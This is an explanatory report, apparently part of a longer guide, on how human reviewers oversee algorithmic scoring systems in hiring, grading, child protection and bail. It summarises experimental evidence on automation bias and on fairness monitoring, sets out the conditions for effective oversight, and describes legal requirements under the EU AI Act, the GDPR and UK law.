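Reviewers can err by following a faulty output or by overriding a sound one. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice even when it is good. A reviewer who accepts discriminatory scores passes the discrimination on, and one who overrides fair scores can add discrimination of their own.

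The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of automation bias, the only reviewer bias it names. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this duty will be hard to enforce because, for many decisions, nobody can establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Experiments can avoid this problem by using cases with a known right answer or by comparing people who received different advice on similar cases.

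### Fair and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The centre first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, then received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" and a "fair" system for each sector. Both used age, education, income and an interview score, and the generic one also used gender and nationality.

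Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, a third with advice from the generic system, and a third with advice from the fair one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how it graded each characteristic. A user could see, for example, that it gave a woman a lower grade for her gender.

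The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and the generic advice, but they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the grades. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

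Even this weak influence changed the results for groups. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred men. The preference for women disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic system, which strongly favoured men. Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians, and the fair system did not reduce this bias overall. The generic system's advice led to discrimination against Italian applicants.

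The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much when they used either system as when they used none. Removing gender and nationality from a model therefore doesn't stop its users from considering them.

The experiment can't show whether the warning about discrimination had any effect, because everyone who used the generic system received it. The professionals also knew nothing about the applicants beyond what the system used, so they had little basis for correcting it. The "fair" system was fair only in a narrow sense, because it still used age, which EU law protects in employment, and income, which may be a proxy for sex.

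#### Company interest and the wish for guidance

The researchers also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and held small workshops with them. The volunteers saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. If the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and said they rarely learned whether earlier decisions had turned out well.

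Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are. But the experiment created a similar conflict by paying people for their applicant's performance, and warning them about discrimination didn't make them less likely to follow the generic system than the fair one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends setting guidelines for overrides and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. If the company sets an override limit in advance, a reviewer who reverses a score is following company policy rather than challenging it.

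### A harsh mark from a machine

In hiring, nobody knows for certain which applicant is right for the job, so it is hard to measure how much of an error a reviewer has corrected. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, avoided this problem by using school marks. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of its five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the right mark. The 5 was too harsh for exercises with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for those with one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system.

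The main measure was what the paper calls the grading fairness gap:

fairness gap = |teacher's mark − correct mark|

Despite its name, this measures error in marking one piece of work. It doesn't compare boys with girls or any other groups, so the study provides no direct evidence about discrimination.

| Original mark | Correct mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
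|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The paper's main result is that the AI label made the gap 22% larger for harsh marks. That figure is the adjusted effect, 0.30, divided by 1.38. The adjustment accounts for differences between teachers, such as age, subject and county. Without it, the averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%. The interval for the adjusted increase runs from roughly 8% to 36%, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

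For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. That result alone is weak evidence that the label had no effect, since its interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But in a test that combined both scenarios, the label mattered more for harsh marks.

Who had supposedly given the original mark explains only a small part of the remaining error. That mark was 3 points off, and teachers' own marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average. Teachers stayed close to the number they had been shown, even with the correct answers marked. A reviewer who sees a score before reading the file may also stay too close to it, whether it comes from software or a colleague.

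If the label has a similar effect in university admissions, it would make reviewers somewhat less likely to correct Alexa's low score, with no clear effect on John's inflated one.

#### Why harshness might persuade

Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness in an AI system as a sign of competence. In the paper, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability statistically account for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, and their ratings of its responsibility account for about 47%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.

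This explanation is less certain than the main result. The teachers rated the grader after changing the mark, so some may have chosen ratings that justified the change. The paper also attributes the effect to a higher opinion of the AI's ability, which is inconsistent with its report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both scenarios.

The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was small and not significant among older teachers and those less confident with technology. The differences between these subgroups are uncertain, so they are weak grounds for choosing reviewers. The marks also did not affect real students. In real marking, teachers have no list of correct answers and may be tired or short of time. Goulas and colleagues note that such conditions could make teachers rely more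 on the AI or judge more independently.

### When equally good candidates compete

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much closer agreement with biased advice. Their study had 528 usable participants, recruited in the United States through an online platform. For each of four vacancies, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for interview. Two candidates were white, two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and memberships of student and cultural groups indicated race. The researchers had checked that the four qualified candidates had work histories of similar quality.

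Participants first chose without advice, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three language models had ranked similar résumés, and in some cases reversed its direction. Severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

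| Recommendations | High-status jobs: system favours white candidates | High-status jobs: participants do | Low-status jobs: system favours white candidates | Low-status jobs: participants do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
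| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants clearly departed from the system only when its bias was severe, and even then they mostly followed it. The system also influenced those who rated its recommendations as poor. When it recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants' probability of favouring white candidates was 44.6% lower than without advice.

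The candidates' equal qualifications make the result easy to interpret but also limit it. Someone who can't choose between four good candidates has little reason not to use the recommendation as a tie-breaker, so the experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a much better candidate because a system recommended someone else. In real hiring, though, many applicants near the cut-off are about equally good.

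Each participant also saw only one moderately biased recommendation. A single recommendation of two white candidates could come from either a biased or a fair system, so the bias is visible only over many decisions.

#### What the bias training did

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants took an implicit association test before choosing job candidates. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and many employers use such tests in training.

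In the paper, the order of the tasks affected choices differently for high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was statistically significant. The 13% figure therefore describes only a trend towards less stereotypical choices, and an employer shouldn't rely on such a test to protect applicants from a biased system.

Wilson and colleagues see more promise in teaching people to notice bias, and cite a 2024 experiment by Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Alexandra Sach in which people relied less on recommendations they recognised as biased. Their own exploratory results fit this. Among people who said the recommendations were unimportant, severe bias changed choices by only 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes, compared with 49.3% when it went against them. Reviewers who know only common patterns of discrimination may therefore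 miss other kinds.

### Discretion in child protection

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given each report a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove a child from the home. The default is to investigate the reports with the highest scores, but a supervisor can override it.

In 2022, researchers reported that child welfare workers using an algorithmic tool had made less racially unequal decisions than the tool would have made alone. The researchers repeated the analysis after the county supplied better data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the corrected figures.

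| Share of reported children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The bottom row assumes that the county would have investigated every child the tool rated high-risk. If the county had investigated only the children in the top band, where investigation is the default, the gap would have been smaller, at 11.7 points, but still larger than the workers' gap.

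The correction also reversed a finding about accuracy. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers using it in the first analysis, but 2 points less accurate in the corrected one. The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

#### A different comparison

These figures show that workers reduced the tool's disparity, but they provide little evidence on whether introducing the tool helped. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied that question using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than reports involving white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%.

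Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to work without people. The comparison is still useful for judging what the workers' discretion adds. The two findings are compatible, because workers using the tool may produce smaller gaps than the workers or the tool would alone.

The newer estimate is based on the assumption that the gap would otherwise have continued on its earlier path, and the earlier trends are consistent with this. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, so an independent replication would be useful. The reductions were concentrated among high-risk reports, where the default applies, so some of the improvement may have come from limiting workers' discretion.

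A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues, covered a period when a technical fault produced some incorrect scores. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was incorrect.

#### A randomised trial

In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a similar tool elsewhere in the United States. In the trial, which covered 4,681 children, teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could also consult a risk score, and they did so in at least 73% of those decisions.

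Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injury, although this result was significant only at the 10% level. The teams didn't investigate more families overall or focus on the highest scores. Their notes suggest that because the score summarised family history, they had more time to discuss what had changed and what worried the caller.

Differences in harm between groups of children fell by half or more, but the reductions were not statistically significant. Teams with the score also investigated fewer low-risk Black children, bringing their rate close to that of other low-risk children. Only about 170 children in the trial were Black, so the racial findings are suggestive at best. The evidence comparing these teams with automatic decisions is weaker still, because the county couldn't lawfully let the algorithm decide alone and Grimon and Mills had to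 estimate what would have happened if it had. They conclude that people with the score probably did better than the score alone would have, on both child safety and equality.

### Judges who override risk scores

Evidence from American courts is less favourable to discretion. Since 1976, Kentucky has used a points system to assess defendants before trial. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, the version in use from 2011 to 2013 labelled 0 to 5 points low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges could depart from the result.

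The Intercept (2020) reported a 2019 finding that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and require cash bail (payment for release before trial) when the defendant was Black. Nobody checked how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. Most of the early improvement after the state's reform had disappeared by early 2016, as judges returned to their old habits.

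The economist Alex Albright (2024) later separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Albright found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in borderline cases and widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. A 2025 version of the paper lowers the overall estimate to between 30% and 40%, and its abstract no longer mentions the racial gap, so that finding deserves less weight. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point to it if someone they release commits a crime.

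Overrides can widen a disparity even when each one helps an applicant. Suppose a recruiter in the running example rereads the rejected files and advances 10% of group A's 560 rejected applicants, but only 5% of group B's 156. That adds 56 people from A and about 8 from B. The advancement rates rise to 37% and 26%, so the gap grows from 8 to 11 points and the impact ratio falls from 0.73 to 0.70. No applicant is worse off than under the system's original decisions, and each override would look reasonable to someone reading only that file.

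Judges also differ greatly in how well they override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines bail decisions in one American city. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, which an average across all the judges would have hidden.

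### What might explain the difference

The most plausible explanation is that the reviewers had different information. Child-protection workers knew what the caller had just reported, which the risk score didn't include. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only the characteristics the system had graded, and Wilson's participants chose between candidates of similar quality. A reviewer with no additional facts can depart from a score only by weighing the same facts differently or by following a prejudice.

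Evidence from radiology supports this. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, while extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, so automation bias was not the problem. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, although the two overlapped. An admissions officer could make a similar mistake if she thinks little of Alexa's university and takes a low score as confirmation, when the score is low because of the same university.

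Additional information isn't enough to ensure good overrides. Judges also know things about defendants that a points system leaves out, yet most of those in Angelova's study made poor overrides. Accountability may partly explain the difference between them and the social workers in the trial, who discussed each family and kept notes. Larger teams of social workers improved equality more, whereas a judge usually decides alone. Judges also have reason to fear public blame for releasing the wrong person more than for detaining someone who would have been harmless. None of these studies varied information, teamwork and blame separately in the same setting, so the relative importance of each is unknown.

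The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. The Allegheny researchers compared workers using a tool with the tool alone, and found that the workers reduced disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the same workers with earlier ones who had no tool, and found that the tool reduced disparities. The Joint Research Centre compared people with and without advice, and found that the effect depended on the advice. An employer who wants to know whether its reviewers help needs three sets of decisions from its own process: the system's, the reviewers' without the system, and the reviewers' with it.

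### Do explanations help people reject unfair outputs?

An explanation might give reviewers the information they lack. The most common kind lists the inputs that raised or lowered a score. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were given such a list. They were as likely to follow a system whose list showed that it scored gender and nationality as they were to follow the fair one. Wilson and colleagues report that other research has had mixed results. Explanations sometimes reduce over-reliance, but the effect depends on the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task.

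In a 2024 experiment by Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl, participants predicted people's occupations from short biographies, with an AI recommendation and highlighted words to explain it. When the highlighted words were irrelevant to the job and clearly related to gender, participants overrode more of the recommendations that followed gender stereotypes. When the words looked relevant to the job, participants' reliance on the AI reinforced stereotypical errors. The explanations changed how often people followed the AI, but didn't help them tell its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones.

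This is a problem for anyone reviewing a proxy. Reviewers are likely to object if an explanation lists "sex: −10 points", but "university ranking: −10 points" looks like a legitimate reason, even though the ranking would have been the fault in Alexa's case.

In 2024, Navita Goyal and colleagues compared explanations of models that used a protected characteristic with explanations of models that used a proxy for it. The explanations helped people notice direct bias but not bias through a proxy. In both cases, they also tended to make people agree more with the model's biased decisions. When the model used a proxy, telling people that the model was biased, or that the proxy was related to the protected characteristic, helped them recognise the unfairness more often and make fairer decisions.

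Reviewers should see what an input is related to, as well as how many points it took off the score. For Alexa, that would mean adding a line about who attends the two universities. Unica had to look this up herself, and a busier reviewer might not have.

### The missing experiments on fairness alerts

Very few studies have shown reviewers a fairness alert and then measured their decisions. The closest include the parole experiment, which explained the system's bias to reviewers, and Goyal's study, which used disclosures about biased models. The Joint Research Centre's similar study included a warning, but no group used the same system without it, so the warning's effect is unknown.

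All three concern a known bias in the system as a whole. A real monitor sends an alert about a particular applicant or a measured gap, and the alert may be wrong. The hiring study that Biewer and colleagues planned would have been much closer to the reviewer's actual task.

A useful trial would randomly assign reviewers to work with or without alerts, and would include false alarms among the real ones. Without false alarms, a reviewer who reversed every flagged decision would get a perfect score. The trial should also measure decisions on files without an alert, because some reviewers might read those less carefully once they have a monitor and miss unfairness that it can't detect.

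## The competence, time and authority a reviewer needs

Handling the alert in the running example requires knowledge of the jobs on offer, the scoring system, basic statistics, discrimination law, and the circumstances of the people in each group. Few employees know all five well, so the employer has to decide what the reviewer must know herself and what she can ask a colleague.

| Step | What a colleague can supply | What the reviewer needs herself |
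|---|---|---|
| Reading the alert | The monitor's settings, from a technician | Enough understanding to say in her own words what 0.73 means and whom it leaves out |
| Ruling out chance | The test and the interval, from an analyst | The difference between "no significant gap" and "no gap" |
| Finding the cause | How the system uses each input, from the provider | Enough knowledge of the job and the applicants to recognise an odd record or an implausible counterpart |
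| Judging the justification | An opinion on whether it would hold in court, from a lawyer | A sense of which cases need a lawyer |
| Choosing what to do | The override limit, from management | Authority over the decision, and a name to call if the system has to stop |

Statistics is the easiest part to delegate, because an analyst can run the same test for anyone who asks, but the reviewer has to know what to ask. If she thinks "not significant" means "fair", she won't ask how large a gap the test could have missed. Similarly, she should know enough law to notice when an input matches a protected characteristic exactly, or when a proposed fix would add points to one group's scores, but she doesn't have to predict a court's ruling.

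An organisation may have nobody who knows the affected groups well. In the Dutch student-finance case, students whose parents had no known address fell into an "unknown" risk category. Someone who worked with refugees could have predicted who many of those students would be, but it wasn't obvious from the rules alone. An employer without such a colleague could ask a staff network, a trade union or an organisation that represents the group. Sterz and colleagues point out that people sometimes can't assess a risk correctly without social or cultural knowledge.

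### Spotting a bias without understanding it

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested whether people without technical training can read fairness measures. With human resources specialists, they designed a dashboard, FairAware, which displays the fairness of a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. Such a system is unfair when some groups get fewer suggestions. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency so they could check participants' answers.

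For each group, FairAware gives four measures. Two compare the group's suggestion rate with other rates, one with the average and one with that of the most favoured group (the impact ratio). The other two concern individuals: how often similar candidates got the same result, and how often a result would change if the candidate's gender or another sensitive attribute were different. The dashboard combines all four into an overall fairness score, and users can change the weight of each measure. Its home page shows the three groups with the worst overall results.

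The researchers recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers online. After a tutorial of about nine minutes, the participants spent about 17 minutes on average on three tasks. First, they chose an attribute, such as age, and named the group that fared worst. Next, they set the weights to reflect their own priorities. Finally, they looked for other attributes that might have influenced the bias. They took the same nine-question test of understanding before and after the tasks, and six of the questions were open-ended.

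In the first task, 42 of the 70 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong, though only four of these picked the wrong group. The 60% success rate therefore probably understates how many people could read the screen. But the task was fairly easy, because the home page pointed to the worst groups, and someone who chose gender and guessed between men and women would be right half the time.

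The median score on the test of understanding was 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards. Job seekers accounted for the small improvement, and HR employees didn't improve significantly. None of understanding, confidence or mental workload predicted who would find the right group.

The paper describes time on task as the only significant predictor of success (p = 0.011), but it also reports that successful participants were younger (p = 0.020). People who took longer may have succeeded because they were more careful, so giving a hasty reviewer more time might not help much.

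Participants' confidence was only weakly related to how much they understood. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings, confidence had a correlation of 0.26 with understanding and 0.51 with familiarity with fairness metrics. The correlation between familiarity and understanding was 0.20, which was not significant. An employer that chooses the reviewer who seems most familiar with fairness metrics may therefore mostly be selecting for confidence.

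HR employees did no better than job seekers on any measure, and those with more years in HR were no more likely to succeed. With 35 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it gives no reason to assume that HR experience is enough.

Verheyden and colleagues conclude that people can spot a bias without understanding it. The FairAware dashboard shows at a glance which groups score worst, so users can point to one without knowing what the score measures. Explaining the bias was harder. The dashboard has a page for tracing how attributes influence one another, but only 10 of the 70 participants used it for the third task. Of the seven who called it the most helpful page, only two had used it for that task.

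A fairness monitor already identifies the disparity, for example by reporting that group B has an impact ratio of 0.73. The reviewer still has to work out what the number means, why the gap exists and what to do about it. Her success at identifying the worst-off group is weak evidence that she can do this.

#### Building in a check

Verheyden and colleagues recommend short comprehension questions inside the tool, with an explanation for anyone who answers wrongly. In one of their examples, users must say whether the overall score would rise, fall or stay the same if a group's balance worsened. They also warn that a simpler-looking interface could make people feel more competent without making them so.

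The employer in the running example could use questions like these:

| Question | Answer | Mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The impact ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.85. Has the gap grown or shrunk? | Shrunk | Reading a high ratio as a large gap |
| The p-value is 0.025. Is the disparity 97.5% certain to be real? | No | Reading a p-value as the chance of a false alarm |
| The monitor has outcomes only for people who advanced, and reports a true-positive rate of 100% for both groups. Does the system treat suitable people equally? | The figure can't show that | Forgetting the suitable people whom the system rejected |
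| An applicant's synthetic counterpart has a lower score. Has the system put the applicant at a disadvantage? | Not necessarily; it may have scored the applicant too high | Assuming that every alert concerns a victim |

Even specialists can easily make the first mistake. The FairAware paper suggests in its discussion that a high impact ratio indicates unfairness, although by its own definition a higher ratio means that the group's rate is closer to that of the most favoured group.

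Such checks are a plausible remedy, but the study measured understanding and did not test them. It also used synthetic data and a single session in which nothing depended on the answers. The researchers wrote the test themselves and included some deliberately hard questions, so the 43% result does not show how much people understand about fairness in general. Questions worth 72% of the marks involved FairAware's overall score, which other monitors may not have, and only 16% of the marks were for questions that explicitly asked what the metrics mean. A reviewer who uses the same monitor every week might do much better.

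### Four conditions for effective oversight

A reviewer needs more than an understanding of the alert. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have causal power (they can change the system or its effects), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation), self-control (they can choose an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (they want to reduce the risk). All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

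#### Causal power

Unica has enough causal power over Alexa's case because she can replace the system's result with her own decision. To deal with a group alert, a reviewer also needs a way to get the system changed or stopped, even if that only means calling someone who must act. The AI Act's duty to suspend a risky system is of little use if nobody on shift can suspend it.

Sterz and colleagues warn about options that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. In hiring, the equivalent might be an override that the database erases when it next updates the scores, or a reporting address that nobody checks. An employer can find such faults by making a test override and tracing it through to the letter the applicant would receive.

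#### Epistemic access

A fairness reviewer needs the facts behind the alert, the relevant files, and answers from people who know the system. The order in which she sees them also matters, because seeing a score first can bias her judgement towards it. Sterz and colleagues suggest withholding the system's output until the person has formed a view of the case. Unica could read Alexa's file and write down a provisional decision before seeing the score of 48. This is harder with a group alert, because the gap between groups is the reason for the review.

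#### Self-control

Much of a reviewer's self-control depends on the job. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a task so uneventful that an ordinary person's mind wanders. A reviewer who receives three alerts a year has a similar problem, and one who receives hundreds a week will get tired. Some variety in the work and feedback on earlier decisions help. In a badly designed job, people may override outputs just to feel needed.

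#### Fitting intentions

The clearest example of a reviewer with the wrong intentions is a racist who oversees university admissions and reverses the results of highly ranked people of colour. A more ordinary case is an HR manager who must reduce unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to reduce unfairness is to invite people who look slightly weaker on paper.

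An employer could give the alert to someone with no stake in the vacancy, but that person will usually know less about the job. A reasonable compromise is to have the manager explain what the job requires and someone else decide what to do about the alert.

People who must explain their decisions may be more attentive. But if only overrides require a report, reviewers have an incentive to accept the output because it's less work. Requiring the same short explanation for either decision removes that incentive.

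#### When the conditions are spread across a team

Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions as sufficient for moral responsibility, so they equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, an employer can't make someone morally responsible for unfair scores just by naming her a reviewer. If she can't change anything, the responsibility stays with whoever can. The researchers caution that legal responsibility may work differently.

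These conditions are defined for one person and don't address group responsibility. In the video-interview example from Gaube and colleagues, the hiring manager, the technician and the compliance officer may together meet every condition while each waits for another to act. The employer can reduce that risk by naming one owner for each alert, who stays responsible until it is closed and can require answers from the others by a set date. The owner also needs a deputy to cover absences, because applicants' deadlines still apply.

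### Time and workload

Time affects both what a reviewer knows and what she can change. A reviewer who has only seconds to respond to a warning can't learn enough to judge it. If the employer's software sends rejection letters automatically at midnight, she can't change those decisions after that. Delaying the letters by two days causes little trouble and may help applicants more than a better dashboard would.

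An employer can estimate the workload before assigning a reviewer. Suppose Unica has 15 hours for all the alerts in an admissions round. If three files are flagged, she has five hours for each. At the highest violation rate Gupta and colleagues measured, she would have about 2,270 files and 24 seconds for each.

For the running example, suppose a file takes 15 minutes and a group alert takes a full working day of eight hours. The monthly workload then depends mostly on how many files the reviewer reads:

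| Monthly task | Files near the cut-off only | All rejected files |
|---|---|---|
| Three group alerts | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Reading files | 40 files, 10 hours | 716 files, 179 hours |
| Total | 34 hours | 203 hours |

The first plan just about fits into one day a week, while the second takes more hours than a full-time job. If an employer promises the second plan but pays only for the hours the first one needs, it will get hurried acceptances. The estimate also leaves out queries to applicants and the provider, which take little work but can take days to answer.

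Software can reduce the number of files a reviewer has to read. For hiring, Sterz and colleagues suggest a tool that sets aside obviously fair results and leaves the rest to a person. That makes the work manageable, but nobody reads the files the tool clears.

Training takes time too. People who see a system make errors during training can become better at noticing those errors later. Old alerts with known causes, such as a faulty upload form, a difference in job mix or chance, would be good practice for a fairness reviewer. FairAware suggests several short assessments instead of one long session, because longer sessions increase the mental load.

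### What the law requires of a reviewer

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, explains that human review has two roles in UK law. It helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and it is also a compliance task in itself. The first role gives organisations a reason to claim that a person was involved, because stricter rules apply to solely automated decisions.

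| Law | What human review affects | What the reviewer must have or do | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversight is a duty in itself | Competence, training, authority and support, with the means to understand, override and stop the system | From December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; from August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the decision is solely automated and therefore generally prohibited | Authority and competence to change the decision, using all relevant data | Since May 2018 |
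| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Whether the safeguards for solely automated decisions apply | Real influence before the decision applies, with authority, discretion and competence | Since February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Whether the rules on automated decision technology apply | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of it alongside other relevant information, and authority to change the decision | From January 2027 |

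#### The AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 14 Human Oversight* is mainly about design. The provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. The system must also let them disregard or reverse an output and bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025).

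These duties cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well. But the articles don't specify how much statistics a reviewer should know or how many cases she can handle, and they don't address a conflict like the HR manager's. The Act requires separate confirmation by at least two competent people only for certain biometric identification systems, and that rule has exceptions.

Verheyden and colleagues argue that a user who has read the interface once, quickly, and feels confident but doesn't understand the metrics doesn't meet the Act's requirement. That seems right for a group alert, though no court has had to decide it.

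#### The GDPR and the Uber case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The legal scholar Metikoš (2023) describes Article 22 as a prohibition on such decisions. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

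On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what counts as human involvement (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796). Uber had permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software had first flagged the drivers using dozens of rules. The company said two members of its risk team had then made the final decision, following protocols that required them to examine other facts as well.

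For three of the drivers, the court found that the decision was based solely on automated processing. Uber hadn't explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that Uber hadn't shown the team's work to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". The fourth driver had been interviewed before the deactivation, which made real human intervention plausible.

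So two employees and a written procedure weren't enough. An employer that wants to rely on its reviewers should be able to show what they read, whom they asked and which results they changed. A conversation with the person affected appears to be particularly good evidence.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for conduct between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings and told drivers too little about it. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine.

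The 2023 judgment is more useful for designing a review than the later fine, because it involved people who supposedly checked the results. The fine shows how expensive an Article 22 violation can be, but *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in that case.

A reviewer at the end of the process may also come too late. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company that sells scores therefore can't assume that review by a client's loan officer exempts its scores from Article 22 of the GDPR.

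#### The UK

The UK relaxed its version of the rule on 5 February 2026, when new provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Under these safeguards, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, organisations must tell people about the automated decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and offer meaningful human intervention. Stricter limits remain for special category data, such as health data.

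Many employers may not realise that these rules apply to them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, examined automated recruitment tools and found that most employers thought the tools only supported their decisions. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) says employers were in fact making solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement. The ICO tests whether a person can really influence a decision before it takes effect. A recruiter who signs off a finished list of rejections would probably fail that test.

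The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, adds independence to the usual list of knowledge, experience and authority. Of these legal standards and guidance documents, it comes closest to addressing the HR manager's conflict of interest.

In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for stronger rules with clearer safeguards and says that the "mere presence" of a person doesn't amount to meaningful involvement. The government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

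#### California

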